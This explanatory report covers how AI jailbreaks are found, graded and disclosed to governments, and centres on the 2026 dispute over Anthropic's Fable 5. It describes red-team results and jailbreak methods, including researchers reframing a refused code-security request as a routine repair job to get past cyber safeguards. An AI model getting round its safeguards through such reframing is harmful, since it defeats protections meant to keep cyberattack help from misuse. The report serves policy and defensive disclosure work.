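# Reporting AI jailbreaks to government: duties, verification and public disclosure

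## What a jailbreak is and how one comes to a government's attention

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse: training the model to refuse certain requests, automated filters, limits on who may use the most sensitive functions, and monitoring of accounts. Governments care about jailbreaks because the strongest models can help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US Commerce Department to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anyone who finds a jailbreak in such a model has to decide whom to tell first, and when, if ever, to publish.

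### Safeguards, and narrow and universal jailbreaks

Safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous, do most of the filtering. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Anthropic built for its Claude models. A first test, which takes very little compute, checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, in every exchange. In a month of real traffic, this test flagged about 5.5% of exchanges as suspicious and sent them to a second classifier, which uses more compute and checks the request and the answer together. The system then uses a weighted score from both stages to decide whether to block the exchange. The second classifier checks both because an answer in coded language can look innocent without the question.

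No layer of safeguards catches everything. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's test results and safeguards, OpenAI reported that its monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Handling the rest depends on the model's own refusals and on later action against the account.

The two main kinds of jailbreak are narrow and universal. Suppose a publisher trains a recipe assistant to give its dessert recipes only to subscribers. A user has a narrow jailbreak if claiming to have lost a printed copy gets them the pancake recipe but no other dessert recipe. A user has a universal jailbreak if pasting the same paragraph of text above any question makes the assistant give whichever dessert recipe the user asks for. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security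 Institute (UK AISI) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information, and contrasts it with a model saying something toxic once.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI argues that a cyberattack run through a model needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that an attacker who must find a new jailbreak for each one has to work harder and gets worse results. A severity scale that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed in November 2026 counts capability gain and ease of deployment as well as scope, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

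There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". Cunningham and colleagues define it as consistent success on a majority of the target questions in one domain, yet their main result counts only attacks that got answers to all eight of their test questions. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold they used and the domain they tested.

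### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software vulnerability by correcting a specific piece of code, such as one that fails to check a password or the length of an input, and shipping the correction. A model's refusals cannot be fixed this way because they depend on an approximate boundary, learned in training, between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Better data can sharpen that boundary but never make it exact. For that reason, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats every model as vulnerable in principle.

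OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two government tests from 2025 that illustrate the practical difference. In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

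From May into August, UK AISI searched for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, OpenAI strengthened the system, and UK AISI tested it again. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings along the way, but it was still possible. UK AISI's findings are not fully comparable with CAISI's, because CAISI's attack had an AI component and some of UK AISI's reports concerned configuration errors.

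Fixing a jailbreak can also hinder legitimate work. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 with a new classifier, it flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Cybersecurity is especially prone to this problem because a defender testing a network and a criminal attacking it ask for much the same help. Engineering can reduce these errors. The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries, and the next refused 0.05%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

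Variants of a jailbreak may still work after a developer blocks the original. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards running, the best attack found in the search let the model solve 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After further work, the model solved none under the same attack. OpenAI also worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI still expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

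A successful jailbreak can make the model less capable. Two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 cut its score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. OpenAI's best attack on GPT-5.6 barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the benchmark tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Anyone assessing a report needs to know how much the jailbreak reduces the model's capability.

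A jailbreak found on one company's model can also work on another's, whereas a software bug normally affects only firms that use the same code. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a CyberScoop podcast episode from September 2026, describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that transferred directly to frontier systems. An attacker can therefore practise without any developer monitoring them, and a report to one developer may leave its rivals exposed.

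Developers and researchers disagree about whether all this puts jailbreaks outside normal vulnerability reporting. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both work in the field, Gleave as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. OpenAI's experience partly supports both sides, since the company blocked individual attacks before launch but UK AISI kept finding new ones.

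### The record in 2026

In January, Cunningham and colleagues reported about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to expose its flaws, and roughly 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's new classifiers. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack answered all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the high-risk attack answered more than five of the eight questions, so it arguably counts as universal under the paper's definition, which requires only a majority. Experts outside the bounty programme had also broken an earlier version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

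In April, UK AISI built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's system card, the attack drew prohibited content from every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration error in the version it provided kept UK AISI from verifying the final set-up. Fable 5 followed in June, and CNAS, drawing on Anthropic's model card, reports that UK AISI jailbroke it in single exchanges within hours and extended the attack to longer agentic work within days. UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, in every round of testing before the July release. It often found them within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

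CNAS interprets this sequence as a shift in attackers' favour, and attributes much of it to an automated technique that UK AISI developed in February, which needs only a closed model's responses to work. The evidence for a shift is weaker than it looks from the dates. Anthropic's January test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions, while the later findings concern cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests are much more alike. The testers also had different access. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see the classifiers' decisions in real time, none of which a real attacker would be able to do.

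FAR.AI's tests in July simulated an attacker with little skill, using an automated toolkit that recombines known techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The toolkit jailbroke SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in every domain for $58, and it jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. These results are compatible with UK AISI's, because a model can resist cheap attacks and still be jailbroken by government experts with inside access.

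Newer models have again become more resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured a refusal rate of 91.5% on its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59%. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

Reports of jailbreaks will probably continue. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and says the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Jailbreaking the best-defended models is taking more time and specialised skill, while the weakest models remain easy to break.

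### Four routes to a government

A developer may report a jailbreak it has found itself. Developers look for jailbreaks with internal teams, automated searches, contractors and paid bounty programmes, so they often learn of one first. But they have reasons not to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, and cite a warning from legal scholars that a written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

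A company other than the developer may report a jailbreak to the government. In the Fable 5 case, researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, and US officials heard about it within days of the model's release. A large customer or competitor has skilled staff and government contacts, but it may also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

Independent researchers have the hardest time reporting a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into them and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance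 on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic does not pay for them.

A researcher who doesn't get a satisfactory response from the developer can approach an agency directly or publish the finding. Publication does not settle whether the finding is real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was one.

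Government testers may also find the jailbreak themselves, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives the government first-hand evidence, but the testers' privileged access can make an attack look easier than it would be for a criminal.

Five public bodies come up most often as testers or possible recipients:

- CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for capabilities that bear on national security and examines their safeguards.
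- UK AISI does similar work for the British government and has published much of what outsiders know about universal jailbreaks.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence for the United States and protects its classified and military systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend US civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, and coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities.
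- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

### Coordinated disclosure

Software security researchers and vendors had to decide whom to tell about a flaw, and when, decades before AI developers did. Vendors wanted flaws kept quiet, but researchers had learned that a vendor under no pressure might never fix them. The compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. During that delay, called the embargo, only those who need the finding receive it.

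The model institution is the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, CERT/CC has since 1988 taken in reports, brought together the affected vendors to arrange fixes, helped the parties keep to an embargo, and published an advisory once the fixes were in place. An embargo traditionally lasted a few months, during which the finder could still share the flaw privately with others it affected. This process gives vendors time to repair their products and assures the finder that no single vendor can suppress the finding.

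The non-disclosure agreements in AI bounty programmes lack that end point. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even after the jailbreaks are resolved. Under such terms, a researcher may not be free to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool from researchers at MIT, Stanford and other universities, has routed reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process since July 2026, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

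Jailbreaks fit that process imperfectly. A software embargo can end when vendors release a corrected version. But even after every vendor has blocked a reported jailbreak prompt, a close variant may still work, and the published details could help someone find it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, while keeping the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

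## The Fable 5 case: a reported jailbreak that took a model offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government restricted it because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic shut it down for every user until July 1. Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from anonymous officials and people close to the companies involved. Their accounts conflict on how much time Anthropic had to respond and how dangerous the finding was.

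### From the release to the White House

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and offered it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, usually answers instead.

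Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gives a sense of the capabilities those safeguards restricted. In a test on previously discovered Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

Before the release, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking the safeguards. A public competition, which used Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable 5's, drew about 100,000 attempts and yielded two jailbreaks, each for a single task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself yielded none from 2,000 submissions. But participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker could do. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it aimed to make universal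 jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 that same week and found a way around its cyber safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. The Fortune article *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Three days earlier, *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) had described both the date of first contact and Amazon's reasons for testing the model as unclear. CNAS also mentions jailbreaks by several other companies, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one. Amazon's finding is separate from the hacker's claim that SecurityWeek reported.

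On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a previously scheduled call with White House officials about another matter. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak and that the officials suggested taking it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-assisted cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said that the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those from other developers, were a concern.

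Amazon has not confirmed this. A spokesman told the Washington Examiner that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

### The calls and the order of June 12

Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12, and demanded that it fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which summarises reporting by Politico, a person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon and that he was on the phone within an hour and a quarter. He took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.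 He defended the model's safeguards and argued that this jailbreak was less dangerous than one that would bypass all of them.

The two sides describe the pace of events differently. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites three officials who described a frantic 24-hour effort to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Herrera and Nolan report that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A source familiar with Anthropic told them that the company had no earlier sign that the government considered Fable 5 a security threat.

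These accounts are partly compatible. Roughly 24 hours passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the government's order. But if officials first called around noon on Friday, Anthropic learned of their demand little more than five hours before the order.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time in a letter signed by Lutnick. President Trump had reportedly approved the decision. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out, so its contents are known mainly from Anthropic. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities and barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The letter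 gave no specific details of the security concern.

US export controls treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States, a rule known as "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign nationals inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Herrera and Nolan describe the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

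### What the Amazon researchers did

Most public information about Amazon's paper comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems, but complied when they then presented the work as an ordinary repair job. It took the researchers several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the patches.

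Kahn notes that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for weaknesses in other people's software. In one case, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Axios article *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that these demonstrations were the main worry, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns. Security teams routinely write such "proofs of concept" to understand a flaw and check that they have fixed it.

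Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. She also argues that fixing bugs is defensive work, so the technique was not a bypass. But Fable 5 refused the direct request and accepted a reworded one, so the researchers did get past a safeguard. Judging by the published descriptions, they had a narrow jailbreak that worked for finding, fixing and testing flaws. The descriptions do not show the model planning or carrying out an attack on a real system.

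### The government's case

Officials had a warning from Amazon, which had expert security staff and a large financial stake in Anthropic. Amazon stood to lose money if the warning damaged Anthropic, which made it more credible than a warning from an ordinary competitor. The warning also concerned a model whose hacking skills Anthropic had said for months were too dangerous for general release.

On June 13, David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI, posted on X the fullest public statement of the government's position. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the safeguards that separated the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber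 abilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly", he said, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

Sacks argued that such a jailbreak could not be minor, because anything that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. He also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. His account was second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government.

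Other officials gave a similar account, telling Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. Fortune (2026), relaying that report, adds that Bessent told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, Amodei's arguments did not persuade the officials, who considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof of a national security concern.

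An administration official also told Axios that the government did not restrict rival models that could do similar things because no other model on the market exceeded the capability level Mythos had reached, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Anthropic's own tests support that comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack, Mythos 5 captured 78% of the available points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 34%. A serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore matter more than the same failure in a weaker model, but only if the jailbreak gave access to those stronger abilities. None of the published technical details show that it did.

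The jailbreak also does not readily explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the model without its cyber safeguards. One possible reason is that both versions share the same underlying model. Another is concern about China. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The source of the suspicion and the evidence for it are not public.

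Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time, after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan report that the dispute had deepened hostility towards the company among Trump's technology advisers. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the export controls, and there is not enough public evidence to determine whether there was one.

Even without a hidden motive, officials had a reasonable argument for taking Fable 5 offline briefly. They could not immediately tell how far the jailbreak reached, and Anthropic could have suspended the model while they found out. They had much less justification for a broad order that gave the company no technical reasons.

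### Anthropic's case

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic argued that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow finding. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so applying this standard to every company would halt essentially all new releases.

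The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complied with the order but said that the order met none of those conditions.

Anthropic also complained that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence. By then Anthropic had seen a written report that it believed was the basis for the order, but the government had not confirmed this or explained in writing why the findings were dangerous.

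Anthropic had its own reasons to play down the finding. It had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to go public, and Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to its business. The tests it published on June 30 are better evidence than its first statement. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It then tried to reproduce the one exploit demonstration with eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded.

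Those results are strong evidence against the claim that Amazon's examples gave attackers something new, but weaker evidence about the technique as a whole. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which other models could also handle. Anthropic's comparison therefore cannot show how Fable 5 with the same jailbreak would have performed on difficult code where its underlying model has a much larger advantage. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, although it reviewed the report with Amazon and the government.

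Anthropic explains the gap in its safeguards by saying it had set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, a zone it calls a safety margin. An attacker can get into this margin without reaching the dangerous behaviour that the classifiers mainly exist to stop, and Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls there. In a later post, which also introduced its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, Anthropic wrote that the margin overlaps considerably with "low-risk dual use" work, meaning tasks that are useful to both attackers and defenders but unlikely to cause much harm.

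### Katie Moussouris's review

Moussouris was well qualified to judge the paper. She helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling software vulnerabilities, set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic chose her and shared the paper with her privately. She told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic that the company was not paying her, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes.

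She concluded that Fable 5 had done what defenders need. Defenders ask a model to repair a file, explain the repair and write a test that confirms it. She argued that no developer could block this without making the model worse at defence. She called the order hasty and compared it with the 2013 export rules on "intrusion software", whose broad wording inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She later served on the US expert group that negotiated exemptions for defensive work.

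Her description of the experiment deserves considerable weight because she had read the paper and her account broadly agrees with Anthropic's. Her view of the order is more open to dispute because it reflects her long-held position on export controls as well as the paper's contents. An unnamed source told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that bringing her in may have made the dispute worse. That remark does not address her technical findings, but it shows a weakness of a review arranged by only one side, which is that the other side may not accept the reviewer as neutral.

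Many security professionals agreed with her about the policy. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 people signed it. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper, so their signatures do not independently confirm its contents.

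### Whether testers had found a universal jailbreak

Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. According to CNAS, UK AISI built a jailbreak within hours. Anthropic's system card is consistent with both accounts, although they seem to conflict.

UK AISI wrote in the card that its first jailbreak worked on single questions about offensive hacking, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in longer agentic tasks, but could not reliably get it to complete a whole task. UK AISI was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model. It called the results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreak took to develop, because the testers had to adapt their methods to a new setting.

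In the same card, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. UK AISI's attack did not meet this definition because it could not reliably complete long tasks, which matter most in a real cyberattack. It might have met a looser definition based on single questions, but the card does not give the proportion of questions it unlocked.

Anthropic's claim was therefore defensible but incomplete. The company had disclosed in its launch announcement three days earlier that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing. The June 12 statement named UK AISI among the testers but omitted this finding.

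Another sentence in the statement is harder to defend. Anthropic said it had not even received a disclosure of a "concerning" narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Yet UK AISI had already obtained malicious actions from Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, had spent five days adapting an earlier attack, then used the jailbreak to exploit a Firefox vulnerability with Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's position was the narrower claim that no disclosed jailbreak had given attackers abilities specific to Mythos. Officials deciding how far to trust the company's assurances would have needed to know the difference between the two claims.

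These results make Fable 5's safeguards look more fragile than the statement suggested. UK AISI and Trajectory Labs used different attacks from Amazon's, so their results do not make Amazon's jailbreak any more serious.

### The fix and the return of both models

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington on the weekend after the order. Over the next two weeks it worked with the government and Amazon to review the evidence, and it trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report.

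Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations even though this version had fewer safeguards. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Stanciuc (2026) reported the decision the next morning in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, nearly three weeks after shutting it down.

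According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure does not measure resistance to variants of the technique. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, Fable 5 may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic did not say how many more false alarms the new classifier causes. A user whose request triggers the classifier gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8.

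Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defenders. The extra false alarms support that prediction, though she was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique. She held the same position after the model returned, titling her July 2 post on her company's blog, *Insights*, "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the fix. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government restricted the model. But the description is Anthropic's and came without test results. It also doesn't show whether CAISI considered Amazon's finding dangerous.

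### The missing steps

The dispute might have gone differently if the government had already had an office to receive jailbreak reports. Jassy raised the finding on a call about another subject, and it went to the Treasury Secretary before any technical body is known to have tested it. An intake office could have passed the finding to CAISI, asked Amazon for the evidence and brought in Anthropic's engineers before senior officials had to choose a response. An executive order of June 2 had called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which Axios expected to handle jailbreak reports too, but the government was still setting it up.

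The government also did not give Anthropic a written report. Anthropic had to work out for itself which document had led to the order, and outsiders disagreed about whose document it was. The Atlantic described the paper that Moussouris read as the White House's report, while she called it third-party research. A short written account could have identified the version of the model, the tasks it had completed and the harm that officials feared. Officials could also have used it to ask whether other models gave the same results. Anthropic published its full answer to that question only on the day the government lifted the controls.

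The two sides had no shared scale for severity either. Amodei called the jailbreak narrow and Sacks called it serious. Both could be right, because "narrow" describes how many tasks a jailbreak unlocks and "serious" describes how much harm it could do. Software companies can rate flaws with the standard Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic acknowledged on June 30 that AI developers had no equivalent, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

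Finally, no rule set how long Anthropic had to respond. A company can switch off a model within 90 minutes, but it cannot train and test a new classifier that quickly. In practice, a demand to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model within the reported deadline was a demand to withdraw it. An agreed timetable could have allowed a few hours to decide on a temporary suspension and a longer period to investigate and repair the safeguards.

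## Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to judge how much harm it could do before deciding whom to tell and how quickly. In June 2026 the two sides of the Fable 5 dispute separately reached opposite judgements. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Amazon had shown officials how to reach parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. Anthropic replied that the capability Amazon reported was widely available and used by defenders every day.

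Developers also need grades to decide which reports to handle first, because the reports are unlikely to stop. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Security teams accepted long ago that software will always have flaws, and they score the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

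The grade should also determine the response. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, as soon as it confirms the severity. CNAS lists steps that a government could match to the risk. The mildest is having the developer patch the jailbreak, followed by limiting access to users who have verified their identity, and then cutting off public access. Neither ties a particular grade to a recipient or a deadline.

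### How the CJS scale works

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor sets the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

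Capability gain is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit frameworks and weaker AI models. The maximum score is 4, for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score because, if it takes an expert to tell which answers work, the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

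Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that a technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Breadth matters partly because a real attack usually takes several steps, and a broader jailbreak is more likely to cover them all.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Skill here means skill with language models, not hacking. Scores range from high for a jailbreak that works on the first or second try to low for one that needs expert prompting and many retries.

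Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is public, or so obvious that it is effectively public, gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle step for techniques that a standard red-team effort would find. A leak can therefore raise a jailbreak's score even though the technique has not changed.

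The assessor then works through four steps:

1. Score capability gain. If it is 0, stop and record the finding as CJS-0.
2. If it is above 0, score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total into a provisional level.
4. Consider whether that level understates the real danger. The assessor may raise it but may not lower it.

Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each one several times more serious than the last. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding points on this scale roughly amounts to multiplying the underlying risks, which helps explain why zero capability gain needs its own rule. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds almost no risk, but in a simple sum it would still get points for being broad, easy to use and well known.

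Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity level. The jailbreak may have produced something that is dangerous enough on its own to need a response, such as a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It may exploit a basic capability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Or it may combine with other unfixed findings to create a much larger risk.

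Mitchell reports that one of Anthropic's own examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rates CJS-4. Another, a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (slipping database commands into an input field) like those in common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

A jailbreak's level does not depend directly on whether the output was forbidden. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

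- Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems.
- High-risk dual uses include writing exploits, penetration testing (authorised attacks to test a network) and finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

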